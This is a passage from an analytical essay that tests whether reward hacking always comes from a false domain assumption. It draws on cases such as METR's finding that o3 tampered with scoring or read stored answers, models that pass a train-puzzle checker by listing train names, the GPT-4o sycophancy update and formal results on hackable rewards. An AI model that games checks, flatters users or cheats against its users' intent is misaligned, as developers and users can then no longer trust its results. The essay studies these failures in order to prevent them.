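Both versions earned reward for the same behaviour under the same r. MacDiarmid and colleagues favour the explanation that the model learns what sort of system it is from what its actions mean in context. In the texts the model has read, cheating is associated with other kinds of bad conduct only when it goes against the developers' wishes. In the reward design problem, the instruction is part of E, so changing it can change L(E, r) even though r is constant.

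This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to store requirements in a reward function. The developers wanted working code from a model that wouldn't sabotage their work. The reward function distinguished attempts that passed the tests from attempts that failed them, but didn't specify whether cheating was allowed. One line of English specified that, and it accounted for most of the difference between the models. The reward code was identical in both runs, so an engineer who inspected only that code could not have predicted which model would be more dangerous.

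The result has limits, because the researchers picked environments they knew to be exploitable and taught the model about cheating beforehand. Højmark and colleagues also cite later work in which giving permission still led to undesirable behaviour. And rewarded cheating doesn't always lead to general misconduct. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a study from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. It cheated readily on graded tasks, but on alignment tests without hacking, benchmarks or grading it did no worse than the regular model. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to do such things by adding a prompt that announced a grade and making the grader clearly visible.

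### When the reward was right

Goal misgeneralization is the clearest case of a gap between r and the program. A system trained with a correct reward function learns to pursue something else, and nobody notices until the situation changes. In the standard example, an agent in a video game earns reward for collecting a coin, which is at the right-hand end of every training level. The agent learns to run to the right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere and found that the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

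The reward function contained no mistake. It gave 1 for the coin and nothing for the right-hand wall, and the game accurately recorded whether the agent had the coin. But in the training levels, "go to the coin" and "go right" both get a reward of 1 every time. Since their returns are equal, the agent must have learned one rather than the other for some other reason, perhaps because a wall is easier to learn about than a coin.

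An example in DeepMind's 2022 account also bears on Turner's argument. An agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it accompanies an expert that does so, and it learns to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and kept doing so even though it could observe that its reward was negative, so it had not learned to pursue reward.

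The coin agent's failure is a fault in the machine, one of the places where Michael Jackson says a fault may lie. If the specification is "move to wherever the screen shows a coin", the agent violates it as soon as the coin moves, even if every domain assumption about coins and screens is true. The developers wrongly inferred from good scores in the training levels that the program would meet the specification in all levels.

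Google DeepMind's 2025 definitions attribute specification gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralization to an underspecified one. This contrast would be hard to maintain in requirements engineering, where a specification may leave things open only if every machine it permits is good enough, as the two specifications for the hospital buzzer showed. A specification that permits both a coin collector and a wall seeker is inadequate, and therefore also incorrect.

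The contrast between incorrect and underspecified rewards makes more sense if r is a criterion for finding a program. An incorrect criterion gives some unwanted policy a higher return in training than the policy the designers want, while an underspecified one gives them the same return. The office robot gets a higher return by covering its lens than by cleaning, so its reward is incorrect. The coin agent gets a return of 1 under either policy, so its reward is underspecified. "Underspecified" describes r together with the training levels, because over all possible levels the coin reward does favour the policy that collects the coin.

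Real cases may not be exact ties. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in one training level out of a hundred, and an agent that always runs right misses it there. The coin collector then averages a reward of 1 and the other agent 0.99. The reward function now ranks the two correctly, but whether a difference of 0.01 affects the result of training depends on the learning algorithm, how long training lasts and what the agent learned first. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied the effect of training history by training agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and testing them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They observe that the field still lacks a principled way to predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its training history.

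## The argument that reward hacking is a false domain assumption

The coin agent went wrong although its reward function was correct. The office robot's problem is the reward itself, which comes from a camera image that no longer shows the floor once a cloth covers the lens. The robot's designers wrongly assumed that if the program detects no dirt, the floor is clean, which is one direction of an accuracy assumption.

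Perhaps all reward hacking has this explanation. The argument for that view has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The requirement concerns an outcome in the world.
2. The training process computes the reward from a signal.
3. The trained system earns the signal.
4. The outcome is absent.
5. Therefore, the assumption that linked the signal to the outcome was false.

The designers wanted the outcome O but rewarded the signal M, so they needed to assume that M ⇒ O. A single run in which M occurs without O refutes that assumption.

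The inference from reward hacking to a false domain assumption is valid but adds almost nothing by itself, because anyone who calls an episode reward hacking already believes that the system scored well and failed its purpose. It explains the episode only if it leads to a specific assumption, for example about a camera, a group of people or a test program, that the designers could have doubted beforehand.

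### The hand in front of the object

The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp objects came from an early attempt to learn a reward function from people's judgments. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a reward model to the answers. If r₁ and r₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the basic formula is:

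P(a person prefers clip 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

A clip whose total is higher by 1 should win about 73% of the time. For the hand, the statements are roughly these:

- R: the hand holds the object.
- Rewarded signal: the reward model gives the clip a high score.
- D1: the reward model gives a clip a high score ⇔ people judge that the hand is holding the object.
- D2: people judge that the hand is holding the object ⇔ the hand is holding the object.

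D1 may well have been true, since the judges seem to have preferred the misleading clips. But one direction of D2, "if people judge that the hand is holding the object, it is", was false because the judges saw the scene from one angle and couldn't tell how far the hand was from the object. The thick white lines that OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes as depth cues made D2 closer to true without changing how the method turns judgments into rewards.

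Christiano and colleagues explicitly modeled human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random errors largely cancel out over many comparisons, but errors from a camera angle that misleads everyone in the same way do not, and a policy can learn to cause them.

### Checkers that accept too much

When a program checks the work, the false domain assumption is usually about what that program can detect. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that got high scores on programming and AI research tasks by interfering with the scoring or by finding an answer that the scoring program already held. The requirement R is a program that does what the task asks, and the signal is the score. The false assumption is that submitted code can neither change the scoring nor reach the stored answers.

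OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, METR's broader collection of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated more than 43 times as often, including in every run of one task. METR suggests this may be because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. METR looked for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and by asking another model to flag suspicious runs. When it compared the two methods on an older model's runs, each missed cases the other found, so the true rates may be higher.

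A model can also exploit a checker without interfering with it. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle lists the trains, the properties of their cars, and whether each train goes east or west. The model has to find the rule behind the directions, for example that a train goes east if it has a red car. A simple checker applies the proposed rule to the listed trains and accepts it if it gets every direction right. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which the checker also accepts.

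- R: the model finds the pattern that the eastbound trains share.
- Rewarded signal: the proposed rule gives the right direction for every listed train.
- D: a rule gives the right direction for every listed train ⇔ it captures the shared pattern.
- False sentence: "if a rule gives the right direction for every listed train, it captures the shared pattern".

Helff and colleagues detected these shortcuts by checking each answer a second time, on a copy of the puzzle in which the trains and cars have new names but the same properties. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list of the old names fails. The table gives the number of answers that passed the first check and failed the second, out of 250 puzzles at each level. None of these models took shortcuts at the most basic level.

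| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to training on automatically checked tasks, which they presume the first three models had and the GPT-4 models did not. The comparison alone can't establish this, because the models differ in many other ways. Two versions of Olmo 3 that had this training also took no shortcuts, although Olmo 3.1, with longer training, took 13.

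A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the puzzles, one with the simple checker and one with the renaming check. With the simple checker, the rewards the two checks would give began to diverge around step 250 and were about 3.5 points out of 10 apart by step 500. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of puzzle, but only the checker differed between the runs.

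The renaming check also depends on an assumption, though a weaker one than the first checker's. A model could describe each eastbound train in full instead of naming it, and the resulting "rule" would pass the check without identifying what the trains have in common.

### User approval and GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model many ChatGPT users were then using. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training had included a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

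- R: ChatGPT helps users explore ideas, make decisions or envision possibilities. This is the goal given in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the matter.
- Rewarded signal: users approve of the response.
- D: users approve of a response ⇔ the response helps them.
- False sentence: "if users approve of a response, it helps them".

The first statement also acknowledges too much focus on short-term feedback. Someone about to quit a job on impulse may like an encouraging reply that day and regret quitting a month later, but the button records only the first reaction.

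Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at measures such as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The users seemed to like it. But this test relied on the same false domain assumption as the training, so it could hardly reveal the problem. Although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, OpenAI launched it because the users' ratings were good.

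The company's later account also suggests a rival diagnosis. It says that the changes together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some invented numbers show why this matters:

| Response | Main signal | User approval | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
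| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Users overrate the flattering response in both cases, but it earns the higher reward only under the equal weights. So the sentence about approval can be false without causing any harm. A defender of the argument can instead assume that a response with a higher total reward is more helpful. For these two responses, that is true under the first weights and false under the equal weights. This change works, but it makes the assumption harder to recognise as a claim about the world, because its truth now depends on numbers that the developers chose.

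### Objections to the premises

**The requirement concerns an outcome.** Sometimes people also care how a result came about. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with the correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number, and the models learned to copy it. Their final answers were correct, so on one reading they met the requirement. Wang and colleagues hold that the true reward also requires a complete and sound process.

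That creates a difficulty for the argument, because in the reference model of 2000 a requirement may not mention what happens only inside the machine. The best reply is to choose an outcome that people would notice, namely that the model solves problems whose answers nobody has revealed. Wang and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing the ID with a wrong answer and seeing whether the model failed. But choosing this outcome changes the assumption that links it to the signal. The assumption is now that correct answers in training lead to correct answers elsewhere, which concerns learning as much as measurement.

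The reward comes from a signal, but a game may have no sensor that could go wrong. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the program reads the exact score. Yet the trained boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. According to Dharna and colleagues, it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

The reply is that the score still stood in for something else. OpenAI wrote of the case, "We assumed the score the player earned would reflect the informal goal". According to the argument's conclusion, this assumption is the one that was false. It concerns the layout of the course, not the accuracy of the score. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been elsewhere or there had been no lagoon. A defender of the argument therefore has to use "signal" to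 mean any quantity that designers reward in place of the outcome, whether or not a device measures it.

**The system earns the signal.** METR points out that its evaluations give the models no reward, so cheating in them shows, at most, that a model learned to cheat in similar training environments. METR is right, so its rates don't measure how often cheating earned reward in o3's training. But anyone who reads a high score as a sign of skill assumes M ⇒ O, as a trainer does, so the evaluation has its own false assumption. The experiment with the two Olmo copies is better evidence for the link to training.

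**The outcome is absent.** Somebody has to establish this without relying on the signal, which can be hard. METR notes that distinguishing a clever optimization from a brittle trick may take expert knowledge. In one task, agents often tried to read answers they wrongly believed were available. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking but was unsure whether they were really cheating, since the answers didn't exist.

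Borderline cases limit the argument's use but don't refute it, because it only needs some clear cases. The renaming check shows that an answer to a train puzzle is merely a list, but there is no comparable check for whether a conversation helped someone. A person who thinks user approval *is* the goal would deny that GPT-4o's update failed. OpenAI's answer was that OpenAI is responsible for interpreting the feedback correctly.

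The model may be to blame rather than the assumption. After o3 had produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On one task, adding instructions to solve the problem as intended or not to cheat made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real research, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts, though METR acknowledges that the model may have recognised the situation as contrived. METR concludes that these models understand what users want but seem misaligned with it.

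I would not choose between the two diagnoses, because they concern different stages.

When a user tells o3 not to cheat and it cheats, the model has violated its instructions, which is a fault in the machine. But training produced the model's policy, so its developers also have to explain how cheating earned reward. A likely explanation is that some checker accepted the cheating.

METR's human testers faced the same tasks as the models and earned money for high scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. A few cheated in simpler ways, such as starting their clock late. The assumption that a high score means a solved task was therefore nearly true of people but often false of o3. Whether an assumption about a checker holds depends partly on who faces the checker, so it can be true of a policy early in training and false later.

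A last objection is that the sentence, though false, was not a *domain* assumption. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used a checker that accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. Jackson defines the environment as what developers find already in place, so if they wrote such a checker themselves, its fault is an ordinary bug. But for a team that trains a model with somebody else's checker, the same bug is a fact about the environment. Whether the sentence is called a domain assumption therefore depends on where the team draws the boundary of the machine, but the false sentence is the same in either case.

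### The other half of the accuracy assumption

An accuracy assumption is an equivalence, M ⇔ O, and reward hacking refutes only the half that runs from signal to outcome. The other half can fail by itself:

| | Signal present | Signal absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome present** | As intended | Good work earns nothing |
| **Outcome absent** | Reward hacking | As intended |

In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, many good fixes get no credit. A model is given a description of the problem and the existing code, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers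 reviewed each of these problems, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required specific implementation details. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description covers a single bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. The audited problems were chosen because they were difficult for o3, so the percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, about 16% of the 500.

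The two halves can also interact. SWE-bench Verified is a test, not a training reward, but developers use similar tests as rewards. If a correct fix earns 0 and some shortcut earns 1, training will favour the shortcut even if the model could have written the correct fix. The benchmark results show something similar. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, skill alone was not enough to pass, because the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model drew on its memory of the project's release notes to supply the parameter, so the tests rewarded memory.

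Developers who add tests to catch shortcuts risk rejecting more good work. Airbus faced the same trade-off with its rule about both landing gear legs. The renaming check on the train puzzles avoids this trade-off, because it excludes lists of names without rejecting any genuine rules, which don't depend on the names.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used to train GPT-4o show how easily people can support one half of a domain assumption while relying on the other. OpenAI defends the ratings by noting that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This roughly supports the claim that good responses seldom get a thumbs-down, which is the half from outcome to signal. The training also needed the converse to hold, that a response with a thumbs-up is good.

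### A sentence to test before training

The claim that "the reward was misspecified" gives an engineer little to check, but a specific domain assumption can be tested before any training. To test "if people judge that the hand is holding the object, it is", an engineer could, in an afternoon, place the simulated hand in front of the object without touching it, record a clip from the judges' angle, and ask a few people what they see. For the train puzzles, they could submit a list of names and see whether the checker accepts it. For the office robot, they could hang a cloth over the lens and read off the reward.

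The main advantage of this diagnosis is that designers can look for situations in which the domain assumption is false before the system exploits them, as obstacle analysis lets them do for handbrakes. Training by reward also reveals these situations, but only after the system has begun to gain reward from them.

The assumption about user approval is harder to test. OpenAI would have needed to measure whether responses helped people without relying on those people's immediate reactions, for example by asking experts or following up some weeks later. Its testers' unease was a little evidence of this kind, and OpenAI has since committed to letting such evidence block a launch.

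A test before training also covers only the situations that somebody thinks of. Krakovna and colleagues say that designers seldom state their false assumptions, which are more likely to be details that "simply never occurred to the designer". M ⇒ O must hold for every behaviour the policy might discover, so a few successful checks don't establish it. But one failed check shows that the reward needs revision, and one check would have been enough to show this for the hand and the puzzles.

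### Who makes this argument

Requirements engineers who study machine learning already reason in much this way. In his textbook chapter *Gathering Requirements*, Christian Kästner uses the satisfaction argument for systems with learned components and calls incorrect assumptions "a much more pressing problem" than mistakes in implementation. In one example, the developers of an online shop that recommends products by their reviews assume that the reviews reflect customers' honest opinions. Kästner observes that merely writing this assumption down may reveal the problem, since sellers can post fake reviews. In another example, an embarrassed wearer may tell a watch that detects falls that no fall occurred, and the developers may then train the next version on that false label. Both cases resemble the thumbs-up button, but the chapter applies the scheme to products and training data and doesn't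 discuss reward hacking.

Bennaceur and colleagues also hold that learned systems often fail because domain assumptions are incomplete or false. Their example is a system that learns to recognise pedestrians from labelled images, so it has no reward to hack. They would probably resist the general claim that reward hacking is a false domain assumption, because on their account a failure may equally be evidence of a poor requirement or an inadequate specification.

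Several AI safety researchers come close to claiming that all reward hacking comes from a false domain assumption, but none of them makes that claim. Helff and colleagues write that models exploit "implicit assumptions" in what a checker treats as correct. Dharna and colleagues separate flawed rewards from constraints that designers left implicit in the environment, and admit that the boundary is fuzzy. Krakovna and colleagues come closest, in their remark about the designers of the sliding robot and its simulator.

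Krakovna and colleagues list mistaken assumptions about the domain as only one of three challenges. Another is reward tampering, in which a system changes the reward function or the people whose preferences it is supposed to satisfy. This fits the argument fairly well, since they trace tampering to the common assumption that an agent's actions can't affect the task specification. The remaining challenge is to capture the human concept of a task in a reward function. Their example is the red Lego block that the robot turned upside down, where the height that earned the reward was measured accurately.

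## Reward hacking without a faulty measurement

The reward for the upside-down red Lego block came from an accurate height measurement, so any false assumption the designers relied on was not about sensor accuracy. In some other cases, it is hard to find any false assumption about the world.

### Three rooms and perfect sensors

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* compares two reward functions, such as a proxy and a true reward, over a set of policies. The pair is hackable if the set contains policies A and B for which

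J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) < J_true(B)

A pair of reward functions is unhackable on a set of policies if no switch from one policy in the set to another raises the expected return under one function while lowering it under the other. The definition does not depend on sensors or intentions.

In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, but the robot's reward function gives 1 for each clean room. Suppose every room has a sensor that always detects correctly whether the room is clean.

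| Rooms cleaned | Proxy return | True return if the kitchen is worth 3 | True return if the kitchen is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Kitchen only | 1 | 3 | 2 |

When the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning the attic and bedroom has the higher proxy return but cleaning the kitchen has the higher true return, so the pair is hackable. When the kitchen is worth 2, that conflict disappears. No other choice of rooms creates one, because any two rooms are then worth at least 2.5 and no single room is worth more than 2. Only the owner's wishes differ between the two cases, since the house and the sensors are the same.

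A hackable pair of reward functions doesn't have to cause trouble. A robot with enough time will clean all three rooms, because that has the highest return under both functions. But if its battery lasts only long enough to clean either the kitchen or the other two rooms, training favours the attic and bedroom, and the kitchen stays dirty.

Designers can also leave rooms out of the reward. If the owner values each of the three rooms at 1 but the designers reward only the attic, cleaning the attic earns more reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, though the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned. Rewarding the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen creates no such conflict. Roughly, an omission is harmless here if the omitted rooms together matter no more than any single rewarded room. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) studies such omissions. According to Skalse and colleagues'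 summary of its result, optimizing a reward that omits some of what matters can make the true reward arbitrarily low, given certain conditions on diminishing benefits and rising costs.

### Almost every imperfect reward is hackable

Skalse and colleagues prove in their first theorem that if a system may choose its actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only in two uninteresting cases: they rank all policies identically, or one of them gives every policy the same return.

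Allowing random choices brings back the conflict between the proxy and true rewards in the house where cleaning the kitchen has a true reward of 2. Suppose that each night the robot cleans everything with probability 0.4 and otherwise cleans nothing. Its expected proxy return is 1.2 and its expected true return is 1.8. Cleaning only the kitchen gives a lower proxy return, 1, but a higher true return, 2.

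The general argument for policies that can draw lots works the same way. We can mix a policy that is best under both rewards with one that is worst under both, in any proportion. Under each reward, every other policy is as good as some mixture. Cleaning only the kitchen is as good as a 33% mixture under the proxy and a 44% mixture under the true reward, so any mixture in between is better than it under one reward and worse under the other. To avoid all such conflicts, the two proportions must be equal for every policy, which means the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Policies without memory can't draw lots once and stick to the result, so Skalse and colleagues need a harder proof for them. The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that are close to the best under the proxy.

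The second theorem is more encouraging. For any finite set of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and still distinguishes between some of them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original statement lacked, to exclude cases where no such proxy exists. If there are only two policies, for instance, a second reward can only agree with the first, reverse its ranking or produce a tie.

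Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts any behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return, even if training would never find it. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they consider very unlikely. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we can't tell from the hackability of a proxy and true reward whether the resulting policy does good or harm. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, based on correlation, is less strict.

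The definition applies regardless of cause, so it includes both a robot that covers its lens and one that neglects the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues treat sensor tampering as a special case of reward hacking. If all reward hacking comes from a false domain assumption, there must be one in the three-room house too.

### False models of what actions do

A domain assumption can also be wrong about what happens after an action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies this kind of error in transition models, which give the probability of each next state after each action. Two transition models are exploitable if, under the same reward function, some policy A has a higher return than another policy B in one model and a lower return in the other.

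The example of the delivery robot and the slippery tile fits this definition. Suppose the designers train the robot in a simulator where the tile is dry, but the tile in the building is wet. The short route then has the higher return in the simulator, but the long route has the higher return in the building, even though the reward function is the same in both places and every sensor works.

The paper proves that every such case can be recast as reward hacking. A new reward function assigns each move the number of times the short route makes it in the real building, minus the number of times the long route does. The short route consists of two moves and the long route of four others, so the new reward is +1 for each of the two and −1 for each of the four. The short route now earns 2 and the long route −4, whereas the original reward function ranks the long route first. The two reward functions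 are therefore hackable, and the construction has replaced the false belief about the tile with true beliefs and an odd reward function.

The converse is false. A counterexample is a machine that can press either of two buttons. One reward function gives 1 for each press of the first button, and the other gives 1 for each press of the second. With γ = 0.9, always pressing the first button has a return of 10 under the first function and 0 under the second, and always pressing the second button reverses these returns. The pair is therefore hackable. But no mistake about what the buttons do could produce the same conflict, because the reward depends only on which button the machine presses.

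The counterexample rules out only a false assumption about transitions, so it doesn't show that some reward hacking involves no false domain assumption. In this theory the reward function has direct access to states and actions, with no sensor in between, and the paper leaves systems with incomplete observations to future work. Suppose the designers want presses of the first button, but an electrician swaps the wires of the two button counters, so the machine earns reward for presses of the second. The mathematics is the same as in the counterexample, but the cause is a faulty measurement. The mathematics would also be the same if the wiring were correct and the designers had asked for the wrong button.

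The recasting theorem is also limited because the new reward function reproduces the disagreement about one pair of policies and may not match the false model on any others. The theorem shows that hackability is the broader notion in a formal sense, but not that an engineer who finds a wet tile should blame the reward.

The paper also calculates how much a small error in the model can matter. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for what follows any action are off by at most one percentage point in total. With γ = 0.9, returns can reach 10. If one policy beats another by more than about 0.83 in the model, the other can't beat it by more than about 0.83 in the world. With γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100 and this limit rises to almost 50. An assumption that is accurate enough for a short task may therefore be far too inaccurate for a long one.

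### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for an Atari game and for simulations of road traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control. They trained systems of different sizes on each proxy and also measured the true reward. They sorted the flaws into three types, which researchers still use, for instance in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026).

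| Type of error | What is wrong with the proxy | Proxies tested | Proxies that lowered the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right quantities have the wrong relative importance | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | A different quantity stands for the same concept | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | The proxy covers too small an area or time | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five harmful cases, behaviour changed abruptly once the model reached a certain size, so the change was hard to predict from smaller models. In most cases the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, even when the true reward fell.

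In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small models learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the cars on the highway from having to slow down. Suppose 20 cars are on a 3-kilometre stretch of highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, everyone drives at 25 metres per second and takes two minutes. If it stays on the ramp for an hour, the others drive at 30 metres per second. The average speed rises to 28.6, but the average journey takes almost four and a half minutes.

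The simulator measured every speed correctly, but the reward relied on a false assumption about traffic, that journeys get shorter when the average speed rises. Pan and colleagues give a similar example of a scope error. A city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets, and the assumption that traffic elsewhere will stay the same would then be false.

In the pandemic case, the proxy combined public health with the economic cost of restrictions but left out their political consequences. Larger models imposed restrictions early, before many people were visibly ill, and so kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. The policy did well on everything the proxy included. It counts as a failure because the true reward also included politics, and strict rules may cause unrest when few people are visibly ill.

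For the glucose controller, the proxy was the patient's medical risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment from the point of view of a patient with little money. Larger models lowered the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. Even so, the larger models' treatment cost more overall. A doctor might still prefer it without disagreeing with the patient about any fact.

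### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Pan and colleagues introduced errors deliberately, while Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for unplanned ones in 19 published papers, ten of which they examined closely. Their simplest check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They presume that everyone concerned would rather the car stayed parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both returns, seven gave the drive that ends in a crash a higher return.

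A second check also caught the other two. It asks how often a car could crash before the reward function favoured leaving it parked. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and crashing halfway −90. If p is the probability of success, driving and parking are equally good when

10p − 90(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 0.9, or nine successful trips for each crash. If a trip is 10 kilometres long, the car covers 95 kilometres per crash. Under this function, any car that crashes less than once every 95 kilometres should be on the road, even though the penalty for a crash is nine times as large as the reward for success.

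Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash. Even the most cautious of the nine published reward functions would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

How researchers chose these rewards partly explains the numbers. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward function by trial and error until the trained system satisfied them. A system that still drives badly may also learn from a high penalty that it should never move, so a low penalty can help to find a good policy even if nobody would accept the trade it implies. Knox and colleagues recommend keeping the true reward fixed and separate from such aids, for instance by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

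The error in this account is the size of one weight relative to another, and it would remain even if the car detected every collision. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that engineers who tune such weights by hand have no intuitive guidelines for balancing the objectives. To find the error, Knox and colleagues had to rely on a judgement about which journey people would choose. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this kind of check into a score for how closely a person's ranking of outcomes agrees with the reward function's. In a study with 11 participants, people who had the score were more likely to pick reward functions that improved the policy.

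### The boat race under both diagnoses

The CoastRunners boat, which circled in a lagoon instead of finishing the race, fits either diagnosis. Its designers made a false assumption about the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course, so we could also say that the reward function left out the goal. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward (a reward for steps toward a goal) that changed the best policy.

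An example with invented numbers shows how the two diagnoses depend on each other. Suppose a boat that finishes takes two minutes and collects 100 points, while circling earns 60 points a minute. In a two-minute run, circling earns 120 points, so it beats finishing. A 30-point bonus for finishing would fix this, but in a ten-minute run circling earns 600 points and the bonus is too small. If the targets never reappeared, circling would earn very little and the designers would need no bonus. The harm therefore requires both a reward that leaves out finishing and a course with a lagoon like this one.

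Dharna and colleagues report a similar case from the strategy game StarCraft II. Researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some units' shields grow back, and the agents learned to let the shields recover and damage them again instead of destroying the units. We can describe the mistake as rewarding victory too little, or as wrongly assuming that a unit can take only a limited amount of damage before it dies.

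OpenAI stated what it had assumed about the score in CoastRunners. That statement is some evidence for the first diagnosis, because it shows that the designers had not forgotten the goal. Few accounts of reward hacking record what the designers were thinking.

### The triviality objection

One objection to the diagnosis is that any case of reward hacking can be blamed on a false assumption. Suppose a driving reward counts progress towards the destination and ignores the passengers' comfort. Knox and colleagues would call comfort a missing attribute, but a defender of the diagnosis can reply that the designers falsely assumed fast journeys are comfortable. If no specific assumption comes to mind, the defender can use a general one, that a policy with a high return gives people everything they want. Every case of reward hacking refutes that assumption, so the diagnosis would always be correct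 but would not help identify what went wrong.

We can make any argument valid by adding a premise. If people want both R₁ and R₂ but the rewarded behaviour secures only R₁, we can add "the rewarded behaviour also brings about R₂". Because Jackson insists on entailment, designers must at least write this premise down among the domain assumptions. But a premise about "everything people want" is hardly a description of the world in Jackson's sense. He requires the basic terms of a description to stand for things that people can recognise reliably, and warns that even "flight" may fail this test in an airline's system, since it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight. The University of Washington lecture slides *Using designations* make the related point that fixing what terms mean allows us to write refutable statements.

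This suggests that a sentence counts as a false domain assumption only if someone could show it to be false by observation alone, without asking people what they want.

| Case | Candidate sentence | Could observation alone refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lego blocks | If the red block's bottom face is high, the red block is on the blue one | Yes: turn the red block over |
| Highway ramp | If the average speed rises, the average journey gets shorter | Yes: time the journeys |
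| CoastRunners | A boat can't get a top score without finishing | Yes: circle in the lagoon |
| Three rooms | The more rooms are clean, the better the result | No: ask the owner |
| Pandemic | The policy with the best health and economic figures is the best policy | No: ask the people it affects |
| Driving | Crashing halfway is better than staying parked | No: ask the people it affects |

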